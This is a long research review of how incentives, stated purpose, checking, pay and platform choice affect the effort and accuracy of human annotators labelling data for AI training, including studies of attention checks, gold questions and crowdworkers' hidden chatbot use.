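Annotators earn the same whichever reply they choose, so they lose no money by choosing the one they think the model should learn from over the one they prefer. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for its opinion of their poem, and 100 annotators compare a blunt, funny reply with a kind one. Sixty prefer the blunt reply, but a quarter of those 60 choose the kind one because they think an AI *ought* to be kind. The kind reply then wins 55 to 45, even if all 100 annotators read both replies carefully.

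Whether these labels are wrong depends on what the developer wants to know. They are useful for training a model to behave as people think it should, but they would bias a reward model meant to predict which reply users will enjoy. Developers could find out how common such labels are by asking some annotators which reply they would rather receive and others which reply an AI should give. If the two groups gave the same answers, there would be little reason to worry.

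Sharing responsibility with many others probably reduces people's effort more than their willingness to express an opinion. Voters in a large election know that one vote is unlikely to decide it. They can still vote for what they believe in without extra effort, but they have little reason to spend a weekend studying the candidates. Annotators who know they supply a tiny share of the data might likewise choose the answer they want an AI to give without checking its facts. Awareness would then lead people to try to shape the AI's behavior without making the data more accurate.

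Neither research programme measured accuracy, so this remains a prediction. An offer of $2 has no incorrect response and takes only a moment to read. At the experiment's typical pay of about $10 an hour, the 5 cents that a responder lost by rejecting every unfair offer is worth 18 seconds of work, or less than a second per round. Comparing two long answers properly can take several minutes, and people who will give up 5 cents for a fairer AI may not give up that much time.

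The dictator experiments did include a tedious task, searching grids of numbers, but participants did it before making the choices that trained the algorithm, and its purpose was to make the money feel earned. In the experiment about later participants, Klockmann and colleagues also made dictators wait three seconds before confirming each choice, to stop them from clicking through all 30. The wait made sense for a study of generosity, but it suppressed the rushing that a developer would want to measure.

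A newer experiment, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan's *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (2026), used a task much closer to annotation. Participants saw the output of a simulated system that detects objects in pictures. Some corrected the boxes it had drawn around the objects, while others gave simpler feedback. The researchers also varied whether participants believed the system was updating in response to their feedback, although the system never changed.

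Believing that the system was learning from them had no significant effect on how accurate people thought it was or how much they trusted it. All groups thought it was getting worse, perhaps because looking for mistakes made them notice more. Honeycutt and colleagues studied people's opinions of the system, which could stay the same even if people worked more or less carefully. Correcting a box, unlike rejecting an offer, can be done well or badly, so researchers could measure how closely each corrected box fits its object to test whether people work more carefully when they believe a machine is learning from them.

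## Field experiments on purpose, pay and checking in online labelling

In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, Chandler and Kapelner (2012) asked 2,471 Mechanical Turk workers, 1,318 in the United States and 1,153 in India, to mark the centres of cells in medical images, and varied what they said the task was for. The work takes care, and researchers can measure its accuracy to the pixel. The task looked like any other listing on the site, and the workers did not know they were in an experiment.

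A training video told 845 of the workers that they were marking cancerous tumour cells, thanked them, and explained that researchers had more images than they could label themselves. Another 798 learned only how to mark "objects of interest". The remaining 828 got the same instructions as the second group, plus a warning that their work would not be kept, and had to acknowledge this in a quiz before they began. Workers earned 10 cents for the first image, 9 cents for the second, and so on down to 2 cents. Each image contained 90 cells and took about five minutes, and workers could stop whenever they liked.

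| | Tumour cells | No purpose given | Work discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled at least one image | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Labelled five or more images | 45.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| Cells marked within two pixels of the centre, average per worker | 67.6% | 65.1% | 61.4% |

Knowing that the labels were for work on tumours mainly affected how much people did. After adjusting for country, it raised the share who labelled at least one image by 4.6 percentage points and the share who labelled five or more by 8.5 points. The warning that their work would be discarded mainly affected accuracy. In the published analysis, it lowered the share of cells marked precisely by 7.2 points. Knowing the purpose raised that share by only 0.7 points, which could be chance.

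Those accuracy figures differ from the table because the analysis counts every image equally, so someone who labelled 40 images has 40 times the influence of someone who labelled one. If each worker counts once, discarding the work lowered accuracy by 3.7 points and the tumour purpose raised it by 2.5 (p ≈ 0.02, calculated from the published averages). The per-worker figures are a better guide to how people react, but a developer buying the labels would get the per-image accuracy. The gain from the tumour purpose may be smaller per image because workers who had already labelled more than ten images were about 14 points less accurate, and a good purpose probably kept more people going that long.

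The warning removed both the point of the work and any chance that someone would check it. Workers' ratings suggest that the checking mattered more. On a 5-point scale of meaningfulness, the discarded group rated the task 3.44, only slightly below the 3.54 from people told no purpose, while the tumour group rated it 4.37. Chandler and Kapelner likewise point out that people who expect no check have no incentive to mark cells carefully. The true loss may be larger than 7.2 points, because more people in the discarded group quit before labelling anything, and those who quit might have been the least careful.

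### A glance at a finished sheet

An earlier laboratory experiment compared what happens when people's work is reviewed, ignored or destroyed. Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec (2008), in *Man's search for meaning*, paid 104 MIT students to find pairs of the letter s on sheets of random letters. The first sheet paid 55 cents and each further sheet 5 cents less. Some students wrote their names on their sheets, and the experimenter looked over each one and filed it. For others, the experimenter put the unnamed sheets on a pile without looking, or shredded them immediately.

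Students completed 9.03 sheets on average when the experimenter looked at their work, 6.77 when the experimenter ignored it and 6.34 when it went into the shredder. Ignoring the work caused about five-sixths of the drop from 9.03 to 6.34, and the further drop from shredding could be chance. Students whose work was ignored could have cheated, but none did; they stopped sooner. The Mechanical Turk workers, by contrast, became less accurate, perhaps because they were alone at home, while the students had an experimenter in the room.

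In another experiment, 40 Harvard students built identical Lego figures for pay that fell with each figure. The experimenter let half the students' finished figures accumulate on the desk, and took apart each of the other half's figures while the student built the next. The first group built 10.6 figures on average and the second 7.2.

### Is training a model a purpose?

Ariely and colleagues call work meaningful if another person acknowledges it or if it has some point. Labelling for a model often meets only the second condition. The labels have a use, as they did for the tumour images, but an annotator, like the students whose sheets went on the pile, may never hear from anyone who has looked at them. Chandler and Kapelner thanked their tumour group as well as giving it a purpose, so their results cannot show how much a purpose achieves without acknowledgement.

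How carefully people label may also depend a lot on what the model is for. Training software to find tumours sounds nearly as worthwhile as helping researchers find them. Comparing two product descriptions for an unnamed client may seem as pointless as marking "objects of interest". Some purposes could even be threatening, since workers who expect a model to take over their jobs have a reason not to teach it well. *Labor as Capital* describes AI firms asking for recordings of a company's best customer-service staff to refine chat assistants.

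Nobody seems to have repeated Chandler and Kapelner's experiment with AI training as one of the stated purposes. The nearest evidence is about people whose work is evaluated by AI. Dawi, Lenk and Singer (2026), in *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, recruited 1,491 American volunteers to write fundraising messages for a food insecurity charity, randomly assigned a human or an AI to evaluate the messages, and offered some volunteers performance pay. AI evaluation reduced effort by 11 to 14 per cent among volunteers with little commitment to the cause and had no effect on those who strongly supported it. Performance pay did not restore the lost effort. The volunteers thought the AI was worse at recognising quality, which appears to be the main reason they tried less hard.

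Already believing in a project's purpose may therefore help people keep up their effort when they know a machine will use their work. But the researchers could not assign commitment at random, and committed volunteers may differ in other ways. The result also does not show that a sentence in the instructions can create such commitment among people who label for a living.

### When more money improves accuracy

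Paying workers more, like giving them a good purpose, can increase the amount of work they do without improving its quality. Mason and Watts (2009), in *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, found this among Mechanical Turk workers. Those who earned more also thought their work was worth more, so they were no more motivated than the rest. Paying by quota, for completing a set amount, produced better work for less money than an equivalent rate per item.

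Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, investigated when money does improve accuracy. They paid 1,000 workers 50 cents each to proofread an article containing 20 planted typos. Some workers could earn another $1 by finding at least 75 per cent of the typos that others found, and they caught 1.3 more typos than workers offered no bonus. Paying the extra $1 unconditionally worked equally well but cost $1.50 per worker instead of 97 cents.

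Ho and colleagues also guaranteed half the workers the base payment if they found at least one typo. Among workers with no bonus, this guarantee reduced the number of typos found by 1.5 out of 20, or 7.5 percentage points. Workers on Mechanical Turk normally have a reason to be careful even when the instructions mention no standard, because clients can reject work without paying and a rejection damages the worker's record. The warning about discarded work caused a similar drop of 7.2 points. The tasks are too different for the similarity to mean much, but both messages implied that careless work would have no consequences.

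In their model, workers choose the quality q that maximises

U(q) = p × P(base | q) + b × P(bonus | q) − c(q),

where p is the base payment, b is the bonus, the probabilities are the worker's own guesses, and c(q) is the cost of the effort. Suppose reading carefully costs a worker 30 cents' worth of effort more than skimming. The worker expects the client to accept careful work 95 per cent of the time and skimmed work 80 per cent of the time. On a base payment of 50 cents, care is worth only 7.5 cents, so the worker skims. A $1 bonus that the worker expects to win 60 per cent of the time with care and 20 per cent without adds 40 cents, and care becomes worthwhile. In this model, a machine audience matters only if it changes what people expect to be paid for, or makes careful work less satisfying and therefore more costly.

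Bonuses failed when they were too small or when extra effort could not help. A bonus of 5 cents made little difference to proofreading, though each extra minute spent on that task went with 0.42 more typos found. Workers transcribing short recordings of heavily accented speech got about 75 per cent of the words right. No bonus improved on that, and workers who took longer did no better. Checking a long answer for factual errors is probably like proofreading, so a loss of effort would make those labels worse. Choosing the funnier of two jokes may be more like transcription, because someone who has read both gains little from another two minutes.

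Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011), in *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, tested a range of incentives on workers analysing the content of websites. Most had weak effects, but workers were more accurate when they had to think about how their peers would answer and their pay depended on it. Ho and colleagues note that the performance bonuses were only 3 cents on a 30-cent job, which may explain some of the weak results. Rewarding agreement makes sense when a question has a right answer, but in preference labelling it would pay people to guess the majority's taste instead of reporting their own.

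Workers may respond to a pay rise partly because they see it as a gift. Gilchrist, Luca and Malhotra (2013), in *When 3+1 > 4*, hired 266 people online and found that above-market pay alone did not make them more productive, but an unexpected raise after they had accepted the job did. Ho and colleagues found no such benefit from a surprise bonus for a Mechanical Turk task that took about nine minutes. Annotators on contracts lasting weeks may respond more like the workers Gilchrist and colleagues hired.

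Workers also react to the reasons given for their pay. Chen and Horton's *A Field Experiment on the Behavioral Response to Wage Cuts* found that online workers tended to quit when an employer proposed a pay cut, but that a reasonable explanation softened the reaction. It also found some evidence that unreasonable explanations made later work worse. Workers may react less to a pay cut when software sets their pay. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, a study of 382 people working in the video game Minecraft, an AI manager cut wages by 40 per cent without harming motivation, apparently because people reacted less emotionally to its evaluations than to a human's.

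Clear instructions may improve labelling accuracy more than extra pay does. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, gave 307 annotators an image-labelling task with either precise rules, incomplete rules or a vague standard. Annotators given precise rules were 14 per cent more accurate than those given the vague standard. A £3 bonus for accuracy, on top of £4.50 in base pay, raised accuracy by 3 per cent. Annotators given both precise rules and the bonus took 32 per cent longer per image than those given neither.

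Employers can also discourage careful checking by making it more work. In *Bias in the Loop*, annotators who had to correct every AI label they marked as wrong made fewer corrections and missed more errors. A preference-labelling page that requires a written explanation for every reported factual error could lead people to stop reporting them.

### How large the audience effects are by comparison

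| What researchers changed | Effect |
|---|---|
| AI judge instead of a human, for captions (Almog and colleagues) | ChatGPT's raw grades 4% lower, human graders' slightly higher |
| AI evaluator instead of a human, for fundraising messages (Dawi and colleagues) | 11–14% less effort from less committed volunteers, no loss from the most committed |
| Tumour purpose instead of none (Chandler and Kapelner) | 8.5 points more workers label five or more images, little change in accuracy per image |
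| Warning that the work will be discarded (Chandler and Kapelner) | Accuracy per image 7.2 points lower |
| Guaranteed base payment (Ho and colleagues) | Share of typos found 7.5 points lower |
| $1 bonus for accuracy (Ho and colleagues) | Share of typos found 6.5 points higher |
| £3 bonus for accuracy (Laux and colleagues) | Accuracy 3% higher |
| Precise rules instead of a vague standard (Laux and colleagues) | Accuracy 14% higher |

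The tasks and measures differ too much for an exact ranking of the effects. Still, telling people that careless work has no consequences reduced accuracy at least as clearly as giving them a machine judge did. If a vendor checks labels meant for people more thoroughly than labels meant for a model, the extra checking could easily explain any difference in quality.

### Paying annotators for gold questions

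To pay for accuracy, a vendor has to measure it, which is difficult when people can reasonably prefer different answers. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend gold questions that have a clear answer and look like the rest of the batch. Their candidates are the pairs on which an existing reward model is most certain.

They tested the idea on 90 Prolific annotators, who chose the safer of two responses in nine pairs. Two of the pairs were gold questions, and annotators who got both right earned a bonus worth half their base pay. Half the annotators saw gold questions that looked ordinary. The other half saw the same two questions with an added line telling them which response to select.

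When the gold questions looked like ordinary ones, annotators who passed them got 92.2 per cent of the other seven pairs right, and those who failed got 81.1 per cent. When the gold questions were easy to recognise, the figures were 90.3 and 83.3 per cent. The disguised questions seem better at identifying careless annotators, but with so few people and pairs, the difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment also cannot show whether the bonus made anyone more careful, because everyone could earn it.

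Annotators can usually pass questions with obvious answers by reading just enough to notice a dangerous response. If a reward model selects the questions and supplies the answer key, annotators earn their bonus by agreeing with the model. Having human experts filter the questions, as Liu and colleagues suggest, would reduce this problem.

Adding more gold questions helps less than one might expect, because annotators can adapt. When the vendor measures accuracy more precisely, they can drift closer to the pass mark with little risk of losing the bonus. Suppose the pass mark is 80 per cent. With ten gold questions, slipping from 90 to 85 per cent accuracy lowers an annotator's chance of a bonus from 93 to 82 per cent. With 200 questions, it lowers the chance only from almost 100 to 98 per cent.

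Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compare this kind of all-or-nothing bonus with pay that rises steadily with measured quality. They calculate how far each falls short of an ideal arrangement in which the developer can see exactly how careful an annotator is. As the number of checked items, n, grows, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for the bonus and to 1/n for steadily rising pay. Going from 100 to 400 checked items would therefore cut the shortfall to about 44 per cent of its former size with the bonus and 25 per cent with steadily rising pay.

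The number of checks matters because expert checking is expensive. On three of the four preference datasets examined, even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 checked labels per annotator to tell reliably whether they were working carefully, because most pairs were close calls. If an annotator produces 1,000 labels a week, an expert would have to redo between a tenth and half of that week's work.

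As a cheaper check, Liu and colleagues propose showing annotators some pairs twice. If η is the share of items an annotator does carefully, and δ is how often even a careful annotator is unsure and guesses, then

P(same choice both times) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2.

With δ at 0.1, a fully careful annotator repeats 95 per cent of choices, and one who is careful on 80 per cent of items repeats 86 per cent. Checking for repeated choices needs no answer key, so it doesn't push people towards the developer's opinions. But the formula assumes that careless people click at random. The check can therefore miss a consistent bias, because someone who always picks the longer answer will make the same choice every time.

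### Reviewers and personal feedback

Vendors could also have a named person review the work, send annotators individual comments or let them talk to the client. Controlled evidence on these measures is scarce. Every annotator in Almog's Upwork experiment had a human reviewer, so the experiment cannot show whether having one helps. The MIT experiment suggests that it does. Students completed a third more sheets when they signed their work and the experimenter looked at it than when the experimenter ignored it, although the signature may have contributed to the difference.

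Feedback does not work for everyone. For *POQue* (2022), a dataset of people's answers to questions about events in stories, researchers read each worker's first 10 to 30 annotations and sent comments where needed, with a bonus for the time this took. They still removed the work of 26 people. Ten had clearly worked in bad faith, but the other 16 seemed to be trying and could not follow the instructions even after repeated feedback. Because every worker was eligible for comments, the project cannot show how much the comments helped the rest.

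Personal review may be most useful for finding the few workers who produce most of the poor labels. *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (2024) reports that a single experienced worker submitted most of the poor annotations in a video-labelling project, which paid a flat hourly rate and did not evaluate quality. Checking that worker's labels would probably have helped more than sending an inspiring message to the whole workforce.

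### What an employer can truthfully say

If people work better for a human reader, a vendor might be tempted to deceive annotators by promising one who doesn't exist. Annotators might well find out, because they discuss platforms on sites such as Reddit. Chandler and Kapelner told workers their labels would be discarded, then recorded and analysed them. But they hired each person only once, whereas a vendor needs its annotators to keep believing its instructions.

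A vendor can instead hire a reviewer and tell annotators accurately what the reviewer will read, for example one label in twenty, chosen at random. If an annotator rushes 20 labels in a batch of 200, the reviewer has about a 64 per cent chance of seeing at least one of them. If the reviewer also comments on the labels, annotators will know that someone has looked. The comments should concern errors and how carefully the annotator read, not the reviewer's taste, since people who know an audience's views tend to conform to them.

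Vendors can also tell annotators that some items are gold questions, which have known answers, without revealing which ones, and explain how the results affect pay. They should avoid saying that they will accept work regardless of quality, because the typo experiment suggests that such a guarantee makes people less careful.

A truthful account of the purpose would name the people the model will serve, such as patients who want to understand a prescription. This might encourage labellers to do more, but it could also tempt more of them to choose the answer they think an AI ought to give.

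No vendor can honestly tell one annotator among thousands that the model's behaviour depends on them. But if only one person labels each pair of answers, the vendor may be able to tell annotators that their choice is the only human judgment the model will ever get about that pair.

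## Measurements of inattention and hidden AI use among online workers

Researchers who hire online workers have tried for nearly two decades to measure how many of those workers aren't paying attention. Since 2023 they have also tried to count how many secretly use a chatbot to do the task. This work shows how common carelessness is and where it is worst, but almost none of it compares workers who expect a human to use their answers with workers who expect a machine to.

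### Ways to catch people who aren't reading

In 2009, Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko introduced a trick question to detect inattention. A long block of instructions above a question about sports contains a sentence telling people to ignore the options and click on the question's title. Anyone who picks a sport has skipped the instructions.

Annotation projects use simpler attention checks. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), which had people label posts about well-being, put three checks into each bundle of 30 posts. Each check was an instruction to select a particular label, and the researchers dropped the annotations of people who failed two of the three. Someone who reads a random half of the posts has a 50% chance of passing, or higher if they guess some of the labels correctly on checks they didn't read.

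A check like this can show that someone read an item, but not that they judged it well. Gold questions test judgment too, as long as annotators can't tell which ones they are. A worker who flips a coin passes a gold question with two options half the time, and five in a row only 3 per cent of the time. A worker who recognises a share d of the gold questions, answers those correctly and flips a coin for everything else passes each one with probability

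d + (1 − d) / 2.

The table compares these workers with careful ones, who get 90 per cent of all items right, including the gold questions.

| Worker | Passes five gold questions out of five | Passes at least four | Correct on ordinary items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything carefully | 59% | 92% | 90% |
| Flips a coin every time | 3% | 19% | 50% |
| Recognises nine gold questions in ten | 77% | 98% | 50% |
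| Recognises every gold question | 100% | 100% | 50% |

A pass mark of five out of five on the gold questions would reject four in ten careful workers while keeping most of those who read only the questions they think are gold. Raising the pass mark therefore helps screen out workers who answer at random, but it makes the accepted group worse if many workers can spot the gold questions.

Workers can spot gold questions by comparing notes, because a vendor shows the same gold questions to many people but each ordinary item to only a few. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) warns that gold questions become useless if workers identify them together and save their attention for them. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) says that when the stock of gold questions is small, they recur and workers flag them. It also cites a rule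 of thumb that the number of gold questions should be the square root of the number of labels a worker provides, or 20 for 400 labels. Vendors can maintain the supply by generating new gold questions automatically, for example by inserting an error into an item that experts have already checked.

Very short response times are good evidence of carelessness. Two answers of 300 words each take about two minutes to read at 300 words a minute, so someone who chooses after ten seconds can't have read both. Long response times are much weaker evidence of care, since the worker may have been doing something else. In *Bias in the Loop*, the time annotators spent on the whole task barely correlated with their accuracy (below 0.04), although slower annotators did somewhat better after adjustment for age, sex and other characteristics.

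Researchers also look for straightlining, or giving the same answer repeatedly. If a labelling page shuffles the order of the two replies, a careful annotator should choose the left-hand one about half the time. Runs of seven or eight choices on the same side will occur by chance in a batch of 200, but a run of 20 is almost certainly careless. This test misses annotators who click at random, but the repeated items described earlier catch them. In questionnaires, researchers can reword the repeated items and check whether each person's two sets of answers rise and fall together, which also catches straightlining.

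### Mechanical Turk's decline

Online workers are sometimes more attentive than other people. Hauser and Schwarz (2016) gave the same unsupervised web surveys to Mechanical Turk workers and American university students. On a trick question like the one about sports, 95 per cent of 396 workers passed, compared with 39 per cent of 85 students. Workers might have seen that question before, so Hauser and Schwarz wrote new ones. On the first, 96 per cent of workers and 26 per cent of students passed. The second hid its instruction in a three-sentence introduction, and 26 per cent of workers and 2 per cent of students passed. The workers also reacted more strongly to a small change of wording elsewhere in the survey, which suggests that they were reading more closely and weren't just good at spotting tricks.

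The workers and students filled in the same web forms, so the form can't explain the gap between them. Some researchers had begun to make workers' pay depend on attention checks, so the workers had more to lose than the students, who received course credit. Hauser and Schwarz also admitted only workers with an approval rate of at least 95 per cent on earlier tasks.

Mechanical Turk has since become much less reliable. Cohen, Lempert and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation*, cite reports that poor answers became noticeably more common from mid-2018 and that attention fell again after the pandemic began. Shimoni and Axelrod (2025), in *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data*, tested more than 1,300 workers in two experiments in 2024. Among questions about phone use or boredom, they included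 two easy sums, two obvious statements (such as that someone who has run a marathon in extreme heat is likely to be tired) and one absurd statement, that a person diagnosed with cancer is likely to feel glad.

In the main experiment, fewer than 20 per cent of ordinary workers answered all five checks correctly. Requiring an approval rate of 95 per cent made almost no difference. But all five were answered correctly by at least 90 per cent of "master workers", whom Amazon selects using its own performance records.

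The marking was strict, since only the strongest disagreement with the cancer statement counted as correct, but a second measure gave a similar result. Each question about phones appeared twice in different words, and the correlation between a person's two sets of answers averaged about 0.7 for master workers and 0.11 for workers hired without restrictions. Excluding workers who had failed the sums or the obvious statements raised the unrestricted group's correlation only to 0.16. Almost everyone passed the sums, probably because they looked so different from the other items that people noticed them without reading the rest.

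All these workers filled in the same form for the same $2 and had the same reason to think researchers would read it, so beliefs about who would read it can't explain the gap between master workers and the rest. Master workers may be more careful people, or they may be protecting a status that Amazon can take away.

Another comparison used 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". People who agree with one should disagree with the other, and most people on Prolific and CloudResearch's Connect platform did. On Mechanical Turk, answers to more than 96 per cent of the pairs were positively correlated, meaning people who agreed with one statement tended to agree with its opposite. Removing people who failed common attention checks did not solve the problem.

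### Comparing platforms

Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023), in *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, found that participants on Prolific and CloudResearch passed more attention checks than people from Mechanical Turk, the survey company Qualtrics or a student pool. But the ranking can change with the checks and the filters. In *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research*, requiring participants to pass two of three checks removed hardly anyone from Mechanical Turk or Prolific, but between a fifth and a quarter of those from Qualtrics.

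*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, posted in 2026, is the largest recent comparison, with 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. It found the best human data on platforms that recruit their own members directly and the worst on marketplaces that combine people from many suppliers. The gap in data quality was several times larger than the effect of automated respondents or of chatbot-assisted people. The study flagged 11 to 16 per cent of responses on Mechanical Turk as automated, and no more than 1 per cent on any other platform. The flagged responses looked more like those of old-fashioned survey bots than those of AI agents.

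Prolific paid for this study, employs two of its authors and built the detection tool. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the tool had correctly classified all 125 AI responses and all 124 human ones in a trial. But Sean Westwood, a political scientist who declined to join the project, objected that outside researchers can't test the tool.

Other tests have produced much higher figures. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, between 6 and 41 per cent of participants on seven platforms failed tests designed to expose AI agents, compared with 2.4 per cent of people tested in person. If the tests catch every agent, the true share of agents is

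(failure rate − false alarm rate) / (1 − false alarm rate).

If the in-person failure rate of 2.4 per cent is used as the false alarm rate, the estimated share of agents is 3.7 per cent on the best platform and 39.5 per cent on the worst. But people are probably more distracted at home than in front of a researcher, and if 6 per cent of real people fail at home, the estimate for the best platform drops to zero. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* raises a similar objection to an earlier study that treated failed attention checks as a sign of bots.

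In *Mission Possible*, Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026) also found high-quality data on some platforms but not others. They recommend hiring many people for a first study and inviting back only those who gave good data for the main one. Vendors could choose annotators the same way, and might then have very attentive annotators even if working for a machine made each of them slightly less careful.

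### Handing the task to a chatbot

Bad answers used to reveal careless workers, but a worker who pastes the task into a chatbot may submit a good answer. AI systems can now pass nearly all the usual attention checks, according to *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a 2026 review.

Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) made one of the first estimates of AI use among online workers in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They gave Mechanical Turk workers a summarising task and concluded from keystrokes and the style of the summaries that 33 to 46 per cent had used a language model. A follow-up on Prolific, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025), estimated that 33 to 35 per cent of 161 workers who received no instructions about AI had used one. The estimate came from a program trained to distinguish AI summaries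 from ones people had written before chatbots were available.

The follow-up also included an experiment with 720 workers on ways to discourage AI use. With no restrictions, the estimated rate of AI use was 27.6 per cent. It fell to 15.9 per cent when the researchers directly asked workers not to use AI and showed them the text as an image, which they couldn't copy and paste. A vaguer request, to summarise the text "in your own words", had no clear effect. Of the 31 workers who showed the most reliable signs of AI use, only 11 admitted it.

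Workers who admitted using AI finished in 22 per cent less time, so on a fixed fee they earned 28 per cent more per hour. The summaries that the program attributed to AI kept 40 per cent of the important keywords, compared with 31 per cent for human ones, but were much more similar to one another. Directly asking workers not to use AI slightly reduced the number of keywords they kept.

More recent figures from Prolific are lower. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analysed keystrokes from 928 participants between May and July 2025 and found that, despite measures to deter this, about 9 per cent had submitted text they could not have typed themselves, which may have come from a chatbot or another person. These participants scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than the others but answered questionnaires less consistently, so a vendor that hired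 people by their test scores would favour them.

AI use on Prolific may not have fallen between the two studies. Summarising a scientific abstract is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot, so people are more tempted to use one for it than for most tasks. Keystroke records also can't detect people who retype a chatbot's answer. The problem appears to be far worse on Mechanical Turk. In one series of surveys with 250 people, the share of AI-assisted responses ranged from under 10 per cent on Prolific to over 80 per cent on Mechanical Turk.

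In a survey of Prolific participants reported by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, about two-thirds said they had never used AI to answer open-ended survey questions, about a quarter said they sometimes did, and fewer than a tenth said they did very often. Many of those who never used it gave moral reasons, saying that it would be cheating or would harm the research. This hints that it could matter who uses the answers, because someone who avoids chatbots for the sake of research may not feel the same obligation to a company training a model. But people who think AI use is wrong also have a reason to deny it.

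Researchers who hire online workers may miss much of the workers' hidden AI use. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from online workers. Only 44 of these had noticed AI-written responses, though 60 per cent of those with more than five years' experience had. Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

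### When the answer is a single click

A preference label contains no text, so writing style and keystrokes can't reveal whether a chatbot chose it. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing workers with each other after taking the chatbot's own answers into account. Suppose a chatbot prefers reply A in 100 pairs, and careful annotators mostly reject its choice in the same 20. A worker who copies the chatbot will reject none of its choices, and one who copies it but adds a few random changes will mostly reject choices that the careful annotators accept, so neither agrees with the careful annotators more than the chatbot does.

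The method worked when the researchers used it to look for this kind of cheating in existing datasets. It would be harder to apply to matters of taste, because an annotator who independently agreed with the chatbot would look the same as one who copied its answer.

An AI's suggestions influence annotators even when they make the final decision. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), some of the 410 annotators saw a language model's suggested labels before choosing their own. They worked no faster but felt more confident, and their labels moved towards the model's. If annotators secretly consult a chatbot, their preference data will probably shift towards its choices too, even if they read both replies and believe they decided for themselves.

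### Warning people about AI detection

People who are told that software will check their writing for AI use know that a machine will read it. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, tested such a warning on 21 writers, recruited mostly from friends and classmates. Each wrote short opinion pieces for and against remote work, with access to a chatbot. A notice told 12 of them that an AI detection tool would analyse their text and that the researcher would record the score. The other nine saw no notice.

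The warned writers spent about two minutes longer on each piece and exchanged more messages with the chatbot, but both groups still copied heavily. On a scale where 1 means the text exactly matches one of the chatbot's messages, the median was 0.95 for warned writers and 0.98 for the rest. The two groups' texts were also similar in vocabulary, sentence length and other features of style.

Tabach then showed pairs of pieces, one from each group, to 251 judges and asked which one a human had written. In 1,999 comparisons, the judges chose the warned writer's piece 54.1 per cent of the time. According to the published test, this is very unlikely to be chance, but the test treats every comparison as independent even though only 21 people wrote the pieces. One warned writer never used the chatbot, and judges picked that person's two pieces as human about three-quarters of the time. Without those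 two pieces, the figure drops to 52.1 per cent, which could be chance (p ≈ 0.07) even if every comparison is treated as independent.

The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a warning changes the finished text. The extra time suggests that people may work harder when they know software will check them, but the groups were too small to test this. The writers also faced no penalty for using AI, whereas an annotator might lose a contract. Knowing about monitoring seems to have little effect on its own. In the Prolific summarising experiment, workers who knew that researchers were tracking AI use were about as likely to use it as those who didn't know.

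### Checking an AI's labels

Annotators increasingly review labels that a model has already produced. *Bias in the Loop* tested how carefully they do this by asking people to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The researchers told everyone that the figures came from an AI, but they had written them by hand and planted errors in some.

Annotators reported slightly fewer errors when they had to supply the right figure for each one they rejected. They were no less accurate overall, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. They judged 68 per cent of the figures correctly, compared with 66 per cent for those who only had to click "incorrect". Neither result is impressive, since someone who rejected every figure would have scored 57 per cent (four of the seven figures that counted were wrong). A small bonus for the most accurate tenth of annotators made no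 difference.

Many annotators seem to have been limited by understanding rather than effort. They caught 82 per cent of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31 per cent of errors that required applying the reporting rules. A gold question with a swapped digit would therefore show that most of them were paying attention, but it would be a poor test of how well they could judge harder items.

A week before the task, 1,230 of the annotators had also answered a survey about AI and automation. Those with more negative views caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. People who dislike AI may check its work more suspiciously, or they may differ in other ways that make them careful. Either way, the result doesn't support the idea that people who dislike machines will do poor work for them. But the figures supposedly came from an AI, and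 nobody compared them with figures from a human. The same people might be less diligent if they were helping to train an AI.

### Other reasons to cut corners

Most of the people in these measurements were taking part in academic research and could expect a researcher to use their answers. Their failures show that online workers can be very careless even when their work isn't meant for a machine. The captioners described earlier pasted text twice as often when ChatGPT judged them, which is the closest sign that a machine makes carelessness worse.

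Low pay and boredom would produce many of the same failures. Someone who earns 50 cents per comparison makes $10 an hour by spending three minutes on each one and $60 an hour by spending 30 seconds. The incentive to rush is the same whether a person or a model uses the labels, provided the risk of getting caught doesn't change. Boredom should also make people hurry as a batch goes on. In *Bias in the Loop*, annotators spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the rest, though they may have sped up partly because they had learned the task.

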